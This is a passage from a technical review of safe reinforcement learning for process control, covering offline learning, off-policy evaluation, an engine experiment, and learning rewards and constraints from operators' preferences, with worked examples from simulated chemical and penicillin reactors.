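Engineers can avoid most of these difficulties by keeping exploration off the plant. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) states that safety and cost make it infeasible to run partly trained policies on a chemical production plant, which leaves simulation and historical data. A policy can make unlimited mistakes in a simulator, but *Safe Reinforcement Learning-based Control for Hydrogen Diesel Dual-Fuel Engines* (2025) notes that accurate simulators may not exist or may run too slowly. A policy can also learn to depend on a simulator's errors, which causes problems when it runs on the plant. For chemical processes, the action correction paper therefore favors *offline reinforcement learning*, which trains a policy only on past operating records.

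Offline learning has its own difficulty, which *HOFLON* (2025), a study of plant start-ups and changes of product grade, describes as estimating the value of actions that are missing from the records. Q-learning estimates the value of an action from the reward *r* and the best value available in the next state *s*′:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Suppose that operators in state *s*′ always used cooling water at 297 K, and the network correctly values this at −2. For water at 302 K, which nobody tried, it extrapolates a value of −0.5, although the true value is −50 because the reactor would overheat. The maximum over actions is then −0.5, so 302 K looks like the best choice, and the error also raises the estimated value of every earlier action that leads to *s*′. In ordinary training, the controller would eventually try 302 K and discover the mistake, but in offline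 training it can't try new actions, so the error remains.

*Conservative Q-learning* counters this by adding a term to the quantity that training minimizes:

$$\alpha\Big(\log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s',a)} \;-\; Q(s', a_{\text{recorded}})\Big)$$

The logarithm is largest when some action has a high value, so minimizing the term lowers high values, while its second part raises the recorded action's value. With only the two actions in the example, one update of size 1 lowers the value of 302 K from −0.5 to −1.3 and raises that of 297 K from −2 to −1.2, so the policy now prefers 297 K. The recorded data then pull the value of 297 K back towards −2, but there are no data for 302 K, so further updates can keep lowering its value.

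*Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* describes the resulting estimates as lower bounds on the true values, which in practice requires a large enough α. It also describes implicit Q-learning, which avoids the problem by never evaluating unrecorded actions. Both methods keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, which helps only if that behaviour was safe. If the recorded process often ran slightly over the limit and the reward does not penalize this, the policy can learn to do the same.

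Data centres provide some evidence from real operation. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhan and others in which offline learning saved 14–21% of energy in a production data centre. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by DeepMind and Google, reports savings of about 9% and 13% at two other sites, where learning from offline data and satisfying constraints were among the main challenges. Energy savings do not measure how often a controller broke its limits, but *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) cites a cooling study in which imitating past operation and then correcting unsafe actions reduced temperature violations far more than reward shaping did.

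### Why a deterministic controller's records are hard to use for evaluation

An engineer would like to know how a new policy will perform before installing it. *Off-policy evaluation* tries to answer this from records that another controller produced. A standard method, importance sampling, gives more weight to recorded runs that the new policy would have been likely to produce:

$$\hat J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} G_i \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

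Here $G_i$ is the return of run *i*, π is the new policy and *b* is the controller that produced the records. The method works only if *b* has some chance of taking each action that π might take.

Most plant controllers are deterministic. If the existing controller always sends water at 297 K in a certain state, and the new policy would send it at 299 K, no recorded run shows what happens next. If a deterministic new policy differs from the existing controller at least once in every run, every run gets a weight of zero, so the estimate is zero no matter how good or dangerous the policy is.

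Random variation in the old controller is of limited help. If it had chosen between two water temperatures by a coin toss at each of the 60 steps, it would match all of the new policy's choices about once in 10¹⁸ runs. Operators' manual interventions add variety to the records, but they often happen because something unusual is going on, so a bad result may be due to the disturbance rather than the action.

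An engineer can instead fit a model to the records and simulate the new policy, but the model has to extrapolate wherever the policy differs from the recorded operation. The only direct remedy is to deliberately vary the plant's inputs within a range already known to be safe. This is a small amount of exploration, and the methods above can help choose the range.

### Learning on a real engine

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Engine Control* (2025, revised February 2026), Bedei, Koch and colleagues trained a policy on a real single-cylinder engine in which the fuel mixture ignites by itself. Hot gas left over from one cycle affects the next, and one unsuitable action can cause a misfire or severe damage. The policy set the valve timing and the amounts of gasoline and ethanol for every cycle. The limit on pressure rise in the cylinder was 5 bar per degree of crankshaft rotation.

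Bedei and colleagues first mapped which actions would respect this limit, because nobody knew beforehand. An algorithm started from a safe combination of settings and moved outwards in small steps along fixed directions. When the engine misfired or exceeded the pressure limit, the algorithm recorded how far it had moved and turned back. Repeated tests refined the estimate. The mapping took 68,000 cycles and involved many small violations, which an engine on a test bench can survive but a pressure vessel might not.

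During training, a monitor used *k-nearest neighbours* to find the mapped directions closest to each proposed action. It interpolated between them to estimate a safe distance from the starting point, then added a small tolerance. If the action lay beyond this limit, the monitor pulled it back to the boundary and the policy received a penalty.

For one group of operating conditions, the monitor replaced 88.5% of the policy's actions early in training, 53.2% after 12,500 cycles and 12.9% after 27,000. Training converged after about 50,000 cycles, or roughly two hours including pauses. The tolerance still allowed some minor violations.

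| Validation run | Learned policy | Reference controller |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles over the pressure limit | 19 | 330 |
| Average excess (bar per degree) | 0.61 | 1.18 |
| Load tracking error (bar) | 0.137 | 0.107 |
| Thermal efficiency | 30.2% | 28.8% |

The comparison somewhat favors the learned policy, because the reference controller, another neural network, could not account for the pressure limit. MPC would have been a more demanding baseline. The result is still important because few studies have trained a policy with several continuous actions on real equipment that it could damage.

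Bedei and colleagues then trained the policy to use more ethanol. The map did not cover the new conditions, so they switched the monitor off and relied on slow changes and less random exploration. Without the monitor, nothing would have stopped a sudden dangerous action. Violations in the validation runs fell from 159 at the start to 64 after 60,000 cycles and 4 after 120,000. The same starting policy had exceeded the limit only 19 times in the earlier validation, so counts from single runs are unreliable.

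### Restricting the learner to an operating recipe

Dean Brandner and Sergio Lucia, in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, restrict what the policy can do. They test this on a simulated industrial reactor that makes a polymer in batches. Besides ordinary temperature limits, the reactor has a limit on the *adiabatic temperature*, which the contents would reach if they kept reacting with no heat removal. This limit guards against the build-up of unreacted material.

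The recipe has three phases. It first increases the feed, then adjusts it until it reaches a chosen rate or a set time passes, and finally closes it while the reaction finishes. Conventional controllers regulate the temperature throughout. The policy chooses 14 numbers, such as the slope of the feed, the temperature target and the controllers' gains, and it chooses them for each phase based on the reactor's current state. It cannot open and close valves at will, so even an untrained policy runs the reactor in a broadly sensible way.

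Brandner and Lucia trained policies for three versions of the objective and tested the best policy for each on 50 simulated batches. None of the three violated a constraint, and each finished a batch on average more than an hour faster than a hand-tuned recipe. They also trained 288 policies to control the reactor directly. Only 58 completed all 50 batches, and the one with the fewest violations still broke a limit in 1.54% of the states it visited, about six times per batch.

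All the policies received penalties for violations, so the difference came mainly from the recipe's structure. Even after fifty batches without a violation, the true failure rate could be almost 6% per batch, and all the training took place in simulation. Safe exploration on a real reactor would also require experts to confirm that every combination of the 14 settings within the permitted ranges is safe, because values that are reasonable separately can be dangerous together. Brandner and Lucia plan to test the method on real equipment and to add more expert knowledge through human feedback.

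## Can operators' preferences teach a controller what is safe?

An experienced operator can often pick the better of two batches from their records without being able to write a reward that ranks them the same way. Brandner and Lucia planned to add such judgements to their work on operating recipes. In June 2026, Gerold, Brandner and Lucia used them in *Enhancing Control in Chemical Processes using Reinforcement from Human Feedback* to improve the controller of a simulated penicillin reactor, and concluded that the feedback helped with both safety and long-term performance. Their results support the claim about performance better than the claim about safety, because the original controller hardly ever broke its limit and a hand-written penalty was equally effective at keeping the controller within it.

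Researchers usually call this approach reinforcement learning from human feedback. It is best known for training language models, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces it to two groups who independently proposed learning from preferences in 2011. According to *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025), research that applies preferences to control has mostly tried to match them and has not considered safety.

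### From comparisons to a reward model

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed the version that most later work follows:

1. The current policy runs, and software cuts short *segments* out of the runs. A segment is a sequence of observations and actions.
2. A person looks at two segments and marks one as better, marks both as equally good, or skips the pair.
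3. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict a reward for every step, so that preferred segments get higher totals.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the predicted rewards, and the cycle repeats with new segments.

Step 3 relies on the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula from 1952 that turns scores into probabilities of winning a comparison, much as chess ratings do. For segments σ¹ and σ², it predicts

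$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward for one step. Training then minimizes the loss

$$-\sum \Big[\mu_1 \log \hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu_2 \log \hat P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)\Big]$$

The label (μ₁, μ₂) is (1, 0) if the person prefers the first segment, (0, 1) if they prefer the second, and (0.5, 0.5) if there is a tie.

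Suppose the reward model gives one segment a total of 2 and another a total of 1. The formula predicts that an expert will prefer the first with a probability of 73%. The loss is 0.31 if the expert does and 1.31 if the expert prefers the second, in which case training changes the network more. The prediction depends only on the difference between the totals. Because the segments are equally long, adding 5 to the reward for every step would leave all the predictions unchanged. The rewards therefore have no natural zero that could mark the boundary between safe and unsafe.

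People also make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is random. For a pair whose totals differ by 10, this assumption reduces the loss a wrong click adds from 10 to about 3. They also trained several reward models on different samples of the answers and averaged their predictions. They asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most, although choosing pairs this way made the results worse on some tasks.

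The method needs little human time. Contractors took three to five seconds to compare each pair of clips, which lasted one or two seconds. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which nobody had a good reward function. A plant expert could give a similar amount of time, but would have to judge changes that take minutes or hours.

A label applies to the whole segment and does not identify which step was bad. Suppose the expert rejects a ten-step segment from the stirred-tank reactor because the temperature reached 328 K at one step, while it was near 324 K at the other nine. The loss lowers the predicted reward for all ten steps equally. The reward model can distinguish 324 K from 328 K only because, over many comparisons, 324 K also appears in segments that the expert preferred.

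### The penicillin reactor and its 2,133 comparisons

In the reactor simulated by Gerold and colleagues, microorganisms feed on a substrate, grow and produce penicillin. The controller sets the feed rate, and a batch lasts a fixed time. The biomass concentration *X* must stay at or below 3.7 mol/L so that the culture gets enough oxygen. With a substrate concentration *S*, the biomass grows and makes penicillin at the rates

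$$\text{growth} = \frac{\mu_m\, S}{K_m + S + S^2/K_i}\,X \qquad\qquad \text{penicillin production} = v\,X$$

The S² term represents *substrate inhibition*. More substrate speeds up growth until *S* reaches √(K_m K_i), after which it slows growth. Penicillin production is proportional to biomass, so a culture that grows now will produce faster later. A controller can therefore produce more penicillin by running close to the biomass limit.

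Gerold and colleagues first designed an MPC for this reactor. It predicts 20 minutes ahead and maximizes the penicillin concentration minus a small penalty for abrupt changes in the feed. They then trained a neural network to imitate it, because a network computes an action much faster than a solver. They used only 25,000 training examples so that this *approximate MPC* would leave room for improvement.

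For the feedback, they cut 350 segments of ten minutes each from runs of both controllers, and later also from runs of partly trained policies. A process expert compared randomly chosen pairs, which gave 2,133 labels. Three rules emerged from the expert's choices, and the team programmed them to label pairs automatically:

- A segment in which the biomass exceeds 3.7 mol/L loses to one in which it doesn't. If both exceed the limit, they tie.
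- A substrate concentration of 1 mol/L or more counts against a segment.
- A segment that starts with more penicillin than the other one ends with wins.

The expert judged the pairs that these rules did not settle. The hardest were those where one segment had more penicillin and the other had more biomass, which suggested faster production later.

The team compared three rewards. The *preference reward* was the average of three networks trained on the labels. The *hand-written reward* was the MPC's objective minus a penalty, with a weight of 20, for exceeding the biomass limit. The *hybrid reward* was the hand-written reward plus the output of a network, which was trained on the same labels so that the sum would predict the expert's choices.

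For each reward, they trained 25 policies for 500,000 steps, starting from the approximate MPC, and reported the best three. The test consisted of 100 150-step runs from different starting states. The return in the table is the hand-written reward without its penalty, so violations do not lower it.

| Controller | Average return | Violating steps (of 15,000) |
|---|---|---|
| MPC | 116.16 | 0 |
| Approximate MPC, before improvement | 96.36 | 3 |
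| Preference reward, best three | 106.83, 106.48, 103.46 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Hand-written reward, best three | 108.85, 105.76, 104.19 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Hybrid reward, best three | 110.05, 104.32, 100.93 | 0, 0, 0 |

All nine policies improved on the approximate MPC. The best hybrid policy closed 69% of the gap to the full MPC, compared with 63% for the hand-written reward and 53% for the preference reward. That ranking uses only the best policy for each reward. When the best three policies for each reward are averaged, the hybrid reward comes last at 105.1, behind the preference reward at 105.6 and the hand-written reward at 106.3.

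### Which minute broke the limit?

Gerold and colleagues also plotted the rewards against biomass and penicillin. The hand-written and hybrid rewards dropped sharply at 3.7 mol/L, but the preference reward did not mark the limit clearly. They suspected that the ten-minute segments were the cause, because a segment lost its comparison whenever it contained a violation, no matter how brief the violation was or when it occurred.

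Suppose the biomass is within its limit now and will first exceed it in six minutes. If segments are placed at random and last five minutes, none that contains the present minute also contains the violation. Of the ten-minute segments that contain the present minute, four in ten also contain the violation, and of the 20-minute segments, 14 in 20 do. The longer the segments, the more often a permitted state is judged together with a violation, and the harder it is for the reward model to learn the limit.

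Some of that blame may be justified. If the culture is already growing too fast for any feed rate to stop it in time, it has left the viability kernel, and a lower reward is a useful early warning. But the same biomass concentration can be harmless when little substrate is left, and the reward model needs enough varied examples to tell the two cases apart.

The rule that two violating segments tie weakens the penalty further. Suppose the reward model subtracts *c* for every violating step, and two otherwise equal segments exceed the limit, one for a single step and the other for all ten. Their totals differ by 9*c*, but they are labeled a tie, so the model fits this pair best when *c* is zero. Raising *c* from 0 to 1 increases the loss on this pair by 3.8. The rule is meant to teach the penalty through pairs with one safe and one violating segment, but when the violation lasts a single step,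 the same change reduces the loss by only 0.38. The size of this effect depends on how often both segments in a pair broke the limit. Ranking two violating segments by their total excess would remove the conflict.

The team then labelled 5-minute and 20-minute segments in the same way and built a mixed data set with equal shares of all three lengths.

| Segment length | Returns of the best three | Violating steps (of 15,000) |
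|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 101.68, 99.20, 94.11 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 10 minutes | 106.83, 106.48, 103.46 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 20 minutes | 101.44, 109.21, 111.53 | 0, 171, 283 |
| Mixed | 108.37, 108.34, 108.18 | 0, 0, 0 |

With five-minute segments, the learned reward fell just before the biomass reached its limit, and the penalty was much stronger. The policies stayed within the limit but made less penicillin, and one did worse than the approximate MPC. With 20-minute segments, two of the three policies made more penicillin but broke the limit in 1.1% and 1.9% of steps. The mixed data set produced three policies that stayed within the limit. Their returns were nearly identical and averaged 108.3, higher than the average for any of the three rewards in the first comparison. This is the study's most useful practical result, although it comes from one reactor and one set of labels per length.

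Theory offers one reason for short segments to mark a limit better. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, study a learner that receives a yes-or-no verdict on each segment. Their bound on the reward lost during learning contains the factor

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\ell\, r_{\max}}{2}\right)$$

where ℓ is the length of a segment and $r_{\max}$ the largest reward, positive or negative, for one step. If $r_{\max}$ is 0.5, the factor is 3.5 for five steps, 12 for ten and 148 for 20. When a segment's total is large, the verdict is almost always the same, so it carries little information. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) had found the same factor for simpler problems.

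According to Liu and colleagues, a segment's length hardly matters if the judge instead reports the segment's total as a number. This suggests using a number rather than a yes-or-no answer for anything a sensor can measure. For example, a computer can add up how far and for how long the biomass exceeded 3.7 mol/L without an expert's help. The theory covers verdicts on single segments, not comparisons, and assumes that rewards depend linearly on known features of the state and action.

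Shorter segments are worse for some purposes. *PAWS* (2026) trained a network on 500 comparisons of 64-step segments and then used it to improve a policy. When the policy updates used segments of 32, 16 and 8 steps instead, the success rate fell each time, because the network's training on long segments did not carry over well to short ones.

### Judging where a segment is heading

The Bradley–Terry formula above assumes that people judge a segment by the total reward within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also consider where the segment leads. In one example, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it when the segment ends. Another car starts on a collision course but escapes with only a scrape. Only the second car has lost any reward by the end of its segment, yet most people would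 probably prefer that segment.

The stirred-tank reactor allows a similar comparison. In segment A, the temperature climbs from 323 to 326 K, staying below the 327 K limit, but a lot of unreacted material remains. In segment B, the temperature starts at 327.5 K and falls steadily to 324 K. A good operator may well prefer B, because the reaction in A is about to run away. A reward model that sums a reward for each step would fit this preference by scoring the temperatures in B, including 327.5 K, above those in A, and would therefore learn the wrong limit.

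Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to *regret*, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible decisions. For a deterministic system, it is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big[\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big]$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the best return achievable from state *s*. Segment A has high regret because it ends in a much worse state than it began in. Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a simple grid world, and regret predicted them better than summed reward did. The rewards learned with the regret model also led to policies that matched people's aims better.

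A person can judge regret only by recognizing the best decisions, which Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, consider too demanding. In their model, people add up the rewards in a segment and then estimate how well the policy they are watching will do afterwards. This leads to a trade-off in segment length. If a person can view *N* steps in total, the error in estimating the policy's value is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

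$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L\,\log(2/\delta)}{N}} \;+\; \gamma^{\,L-1}\,\nu$$

Longer segments increase the first term, because fewer of them fit in the same viewing time. They reduce the second term, where ν is the largest error in the person's forecast, because the person sees more of the outcome and has to forecast less of it. In tests on a simulated running robot, with a computer in place of the human judge, the best segment length increased with the total viewing time. Fairly short segments therefore suit an expert with only a few hours to spare, provided the expert's forecasts are good.

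The bioreactor results are consistent with this. In 20-minute segments, the expert could see how steeply the penicillin concentration was rising, and often preferred the segment with more biomass because it would produce penicillin faster. The resulting reward model mainly rewarded biomass rather than penicillin. But biomass also has a limit, so rewarding it pushed policies towards exceeding that limit, which the other labels were meant to prevent.

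The learned reward also counts the benefit of biomass twice. The expert liked biomass because it would lead to penicillin later. The reward model converts this expected benefit into reward at every step, and the policy is rewarded again when the penicillin appears. A regret model would avoid this because it treats the value of the end state as a forecast rather than as reward already earned.

When only one segment in a pair broke the limit, the automatic rule ignored whether the concentration was moving towards or away from the limit. It would prefer a segment that was about to exceed 3.7 mol/L over one that started slightly above it and recovered. This protects the reward model from learning the wrong limit, but it also discards the foresight that makes an expert's judgement valuable.

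### Training the policy directly on the comparisons

A reward model adds a source of error, since the policy can exploit its mistakes. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) found that reward models learned from preferences often failed to capture the true reward. The paper's method, DPPO, skips the reward model and moves the policy towards the actions in preferred segments. It differs from *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a similarly named method for language models.

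DPPO first measures the distance *d* between a policy and a segment. At each recorded state, it compares the policy's action with the recorded action, and it averages these gaps over the segment. For a preferred segment σ⁺ and a rejected segment σ⁻, the policy's score is

$$\log \frac{e^{-d(\pi,\sigma^+)}}{e^{-d(\pi,\sigma^+)} + e^{-\lambda\, d(\pi,\sigma^-)}}$$

Training raises this score, which is higher when the policy is closer to the preferred segment than to the rejected one. If λ were 1, distances of 0.2 and 0.6 would score the same as 5.2 and 5.6, so the policy could drift far from both segments without lowering its score. Setting λ below 1 makes the score fall when both distances grow by the same amount. An and colleagues tested DPPO on simulated robots with 100 to 500 human labels per task, and it matched or beat methods that use a reward model.

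Gerold and colleagues applied DPPO to their ten-minute segments. Because the method is sensitive to λ, they tried several settings and reported the best three policies.

| Policy | Average return | Violating steps (of 15,000) | Average excess (mol/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPPO, first | 112.19 | 1,857 | 0.016 |
| DPPO, second | 111.29 | 4,376 | 0.022 |
| DPPO, third | 109.73 | 1,575 | 0.013 |

DPPO's best return is higher than that of any policy trained with a reward model, but its policies broke the limit in 10% to 29% of all steps. In the run that Gerold and colleagues plotted, the DPPO policy behaved much like the MPC, except that the biomass settled slightly above 3.7 mol/L instead of at or below it. They attribute this to small approximation errors. DPPO's score compares only feed rates, and the limit affects it only through the choice of preferred segments. A policy that copies a controller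 running right at a limit will exceed that limit whenever it feeds slightly too much.

The violations partly explain the high return. The reactor's equations do not include oxygen, so the simulated culture keeps growing and producing above the limit. The return also excludes the penalty. Subtracting 20 times the excess in mol/L at each violating step would lower the three returns to about 106.2, 92.0 and 105.6, all below the 106.83 of the best policy trained with the preference reward.

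An average excess of 0.016 mol/L is only 0.4% of the limit, so a small back-off might remove most of the violations. The engineer could, for example, have the labelling rule reject any segment above 3.65 mol/L. This would reduce the amount of penicillin produced, and the margin would need testing because the largest excess could be well above the average.

### How much of the safety came from the preferences?

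The approximate MPC broke the limit in only three of 15,000 steps before anyone gave feedback, which left very little to improve. Those three steps could all belong to a single run. A policy that breaks the limit in one run out of 100 has a 37% chance of completing 100 new runs without a violation.

The hand-written reward gave equally clean results without using any comparisons. The hybrid reward contains the same penalty, so its clean results cannot show that preferences taught the limit. Only the policies trained on the preference reward alone can show that, and their labels came partly from a program in which engineers had entered the exact limit. With ten-minute segments, the reward model recovered that limit imprecisely from the comparisons. A more demanding test would use a hazard that operators recognize but for which nobody has written a rule.

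Reporting only the best three of 25 policies also makes the training method look more reliable than it may be. If each policy had only a one in five chance of passing the test without a violation, there would still be a 90% chance that at least three of the 25 would pass. An engineer can legitimately train 25 policies and install the best, but should first test that policy again on new starting states.

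The differences in return are uncertain too. Each policy's returns had a standard deviation of about 20 across starting states, so the standard error of each average is about 2. The best hybrid policy beat the best preference policy by 3.2. If all the policies faced the same starting states, comparing them state by state would be more precise, but it would not account for randomness in training. The average returns of the three best hybrid policies differ by up to 9, although the policies share a reward and starting policy.

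These objections do not show that preferences made the reactor less safe, and the results for mixed segment lengths are encouraging. But the policies from 20-minute segments and from DPPO show that the same kind of feedback can increase the number of steps with violations from three to hundreds or thousands.

### What the expert's judgement added

The preferences added knowledge about how to run the process well. The hand-written reward does not depend on the substrate concentration. Gerold and colleagues had seen some policies get stuck feeding far too much substrate, which slows growth and eventually reduces the yield. They included segments from these policies in the comparisons, and both the preference reward and the hybrid reward then gave lower values to high substrate concentrations.

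In principle, a policy trained on the hand-written reward could learn to avoid overfeeding, because overfeeding leads to less penicillin later. The learned reward falls as soon as overfeeding happens, which makes a good policy easier to find. An engineer could also have added a penalty for substrate above 1 mol/L by hand, since the labelling rule used that threshold.

The trade-off between biomass and penicillin depended more on the expert. There was no rule for how much penicillin to give up now for faster production later, so the expert decided case by case. The hybrid reward came to favor biomass slightly but still dropped sharply at the limit. Comparisons seem most useful for questions like this, where experts can recognize a good compromise but would struggle to quantify it.

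The comparisons have to cover the situations that a policy might reach. Gerold and colleagues warn that a reward model can give high rewards to bad states that are missing from its data. Their 20-minute model did this for very low penicillin concentrations, probably because few segments contained them. The team therefore expected to repeat the cycle of labelling and training several times. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that a policy may also learn to exploit errors in people's judgement. At a plant, an expert who sees only the recorded measurements could prefer a run that looks calm because a sensor has failed.

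### Correcting a hand-written reward

A hybrid reward lets engineers specify the part they know and learn the rest from comparisons. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) tested this design on robots by keeping an initial reward fixed, such as the distance to a target, and training a network to add a correction. In a simulated task where a robot arm presses a button, they started from a reward learned from demonstrations. Adjusting that reward with comparisons levelled off at a 20% success rate, while keeping it fixed and adding a correction reached 100%. A program supplied most of the preferences in their simulations, so the labels were more consistent than a person's would be.

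Their method even coped with initial rewards that had the wrong sign. This helps when the initial reward may be wrong, but it also means that a correction can cancel a correct penalty. Cao and colleagues limit the correction to values between −1 and 1, which suggests a safeguard for plants. With such a limit, the correction can favour one state over another by at most 2. If the penalty is 20 per mol/L, the correction can cancel the penalty for an excess of up to 0.1 mol/L. An engineer could choose the penalty or the limit on the correction so that this range is acceptably small, or add a fixed penalty of more than 2 for any violation.

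*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) restricts the correction in a different way. A person compares runs of the newly trained policy with runs of a trusted reference policy. Training keeps the correction close to zero for pairs that the hand-written reward ranks correctly. For pairs it ranks wrongly, training lowers the worse run's reward and leaves the better run's mostly unchanged. These restrictions fade over time in case the initial reward needs larger changes.

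In tests designed to provoke reward hacking, this method matched or beat the alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch, and needed far fewer comparisons. It would suit the overfeeding policies in the penicillin reactor, because comparing their runs with the MPC's would reduce the reward for overfeeding but keep the penalty for excess biomass wherever it already agreed with the expert. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ask people to compare whole runs, which avoids having to guess how a segment will end but makes it harder to find the step that caused a problem.

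### Leaving the limits in the constraints

Preferences can also shape a controller without changing its limits. *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences* (2025) trains a model of the user's preferences on pairwise comparisons of trajectories and uses it to tune an MPC. The solver still applies the constraints explicitly. In the penicillin reactor, an expert's preference for biomass could then change how the controller approaches the 3.7 mol/L limit, but no number of comparisons could make a plan that exceeds it acceptable. This protection would still depend on the accuracy of the plant model, as in any MPC.

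*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) reviews methods that adjust a controller's settings by repeatedly asking a person which of two results is better. Tuning a controller this way requires learning fewer parameters than training a neural-network policy. It also avoids the need to write a formal objective, which often has to be tuned in place of the controller. The review cites a simulated study in which a preference-based method satisfied users sooner than random search did. However, *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) points out that the questions take time to answer, because a person has to study two complete trajectories for each one.

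When MPC is too slow or too hard to build, a safety filter can impose the limits on a policy trained from preferences. Both methods require someone to state the limits. If operators can recognize danger but cannot express it as a formula, the constraint has to be learned from their judgements, for example through a cost model kept separate from the reward.

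## Can the constraint itself be learned from human judgement?

Engineers can learn a constraint from people without mixing it into the reward by training a separate cost model on judgements about safety alone. They can then use this model wherever they would use a hand-written cost. A Lagrangian method can cap the expected total cost, or a safety filter can reject actions with a high predicted cost. If a single learned reward covers both production and safety, a large enough gain in production can outweigh the learned penalty for danger. A cap on a separate cost applies regardless of the gain in production, and engineers can test the cost model by itself.

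Four kinds of feedback can train such a model, and each leaves something unknown:

| Feedback | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe label on a segment | Whether anything unsafe happened in it | Which step was unsafe, and how bad it was |
| Comparison of two runs for safety | Which run was more dangerous | How much more dangerous, and whether either was acceptable |
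| Emergency stop or manual takeover | That the operator judged the situation unacceptable | What would have happened otherwise |
| Demonstrations within the limits | Where competent operators take the plant | Why they avoid everywhere else |

### Labels on segments

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, ask an evaluator to mark a segment unsafe if any step in it was unsafe. A model that gives each step a probability of being safe could multiply these to get the probability for the segment. But 200 steps at 99% each multiply to only 13%, and for long segments the product collapses towards zero, which makes training unstable. Chirra and colleagues instead give every step its segment's label and train an ordinary classifier. With enough data, it learns

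$$\hat p = \frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}} + n_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the estimated probability that a step is safe, and $n_{\text{safe}}$ and $n_{\text{unsafe}}$ count how often that step occurs in segments labelled safe and unsafe. A step gets a cost of 1 if this value is below one half, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the stirred-tank reactor at 325 K appears in 30 safe segments and in 50 unsafe ones, because the temperature often passed 327 K a few steps later. The formula gives 30/80 = 0.375, so the model treats a permitted state as a violation. An unsafe step never appears in a segment labelled safe, so the model always classifies it as unsafe. The learned cost is therefore never lower than the true cost, and a policy that meets the cap on the learned cost also meets it on the true cost.

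That proof assumes data on every state and an evaluator who makes no mistakes. If an operator overlooks the violation in six of the ten segments that contain an unsafe step, the formula gives 0.6 and the model classifies the step as safe. Only having the operator label every step separately is certain to remove the overestimate.

To save the evaluator's time, the method shows only runs with enough unfamiliar states, which came to about 1,950 queries in one comparison. On 7 of 11 benchmark tasks with simulated robots, the policies earned roughly 80% or more of the reward earned by the best policy with access to the true cost. A script using the true cost supplied all the labels. On the hardest tasks, it had to label every step because the robots touched small obstacles only briefly.

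Chirra and colleagues also reused a cost model from one simulated robot to train another of a different shape, without new labels. On one task, the second robot broke its limit in 0.18% of steps, compared with 0.63% for a robot trained on the true cost. They had left the robot's speed and acceleration out of the cost model so that it would transfer. Something similar might work between two reactors if the hazard depends only on quantities that both have sensors for.

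### Comparisons and rare, severe violations

A cost function can be learned from people's judgements of which of two runs is safer, using the Bradley–Terry model and giving the safer run the lower cost. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) adds a label for each run, marking it safe or unsafe. It treats the label as a comparison with an imaginary run exactly at the limit, whose learned cost is zero. This sets the boundary between safe and unsafe runs but does not determine how severe a violation is.

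Suppose a plant caps average damage at 5 units per run. If 95 of 100 runs do no damage and 5 do 200 units each, the average is 10, twice the cap. A cost model could score each good run −1 and each bad run +3. It would label every run correctly and rank the bad runs below the good ones, but the average score would be −0.8, so constrained training would accept the policy. Li and colleagues argue that true costs often have such a long tail, because one violation tends to trigger others, while the ordinary preference model tends to learn a symmetric distribution.

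Their remedy is a *dead zone* of width δ above the limit. Training pushes the learned cost $\hat C$ of an unsafe run above δ instead of just above zero, by minimizing

$$-\log \operatorname{sigmoid}(\hat C - \delta)$$

For an unsafe run with a learned cost of 1, a dead zone of 1 increases the push from 0.27 to 0.50. During policy training, the method also adjusts δ so that the share of runs the model predicts are unsafe matches the share people label unsafe.

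The table shows the true average cost on three simulated navigation tasks, with the return in brackets. The benchmark is a policy trained on the true cost.

| Task and cap | True cost known | Dead zone | Ordinary preference model | Segment labels (Chirra and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 20.7 (23.5) | 18.5 (23.4) | 27.0 (24.3) | 8.2 (5.8) |
| Push, 35 | 36.2 (4.8) | 34.9 (3.2) | 41.9 (4.1) | 20.1 (1.1) |
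| Button, 40 | 38.3 (9.0) | 37.5 (8.7) | 50.8 (9.0) | 4.3 (−2.0) |

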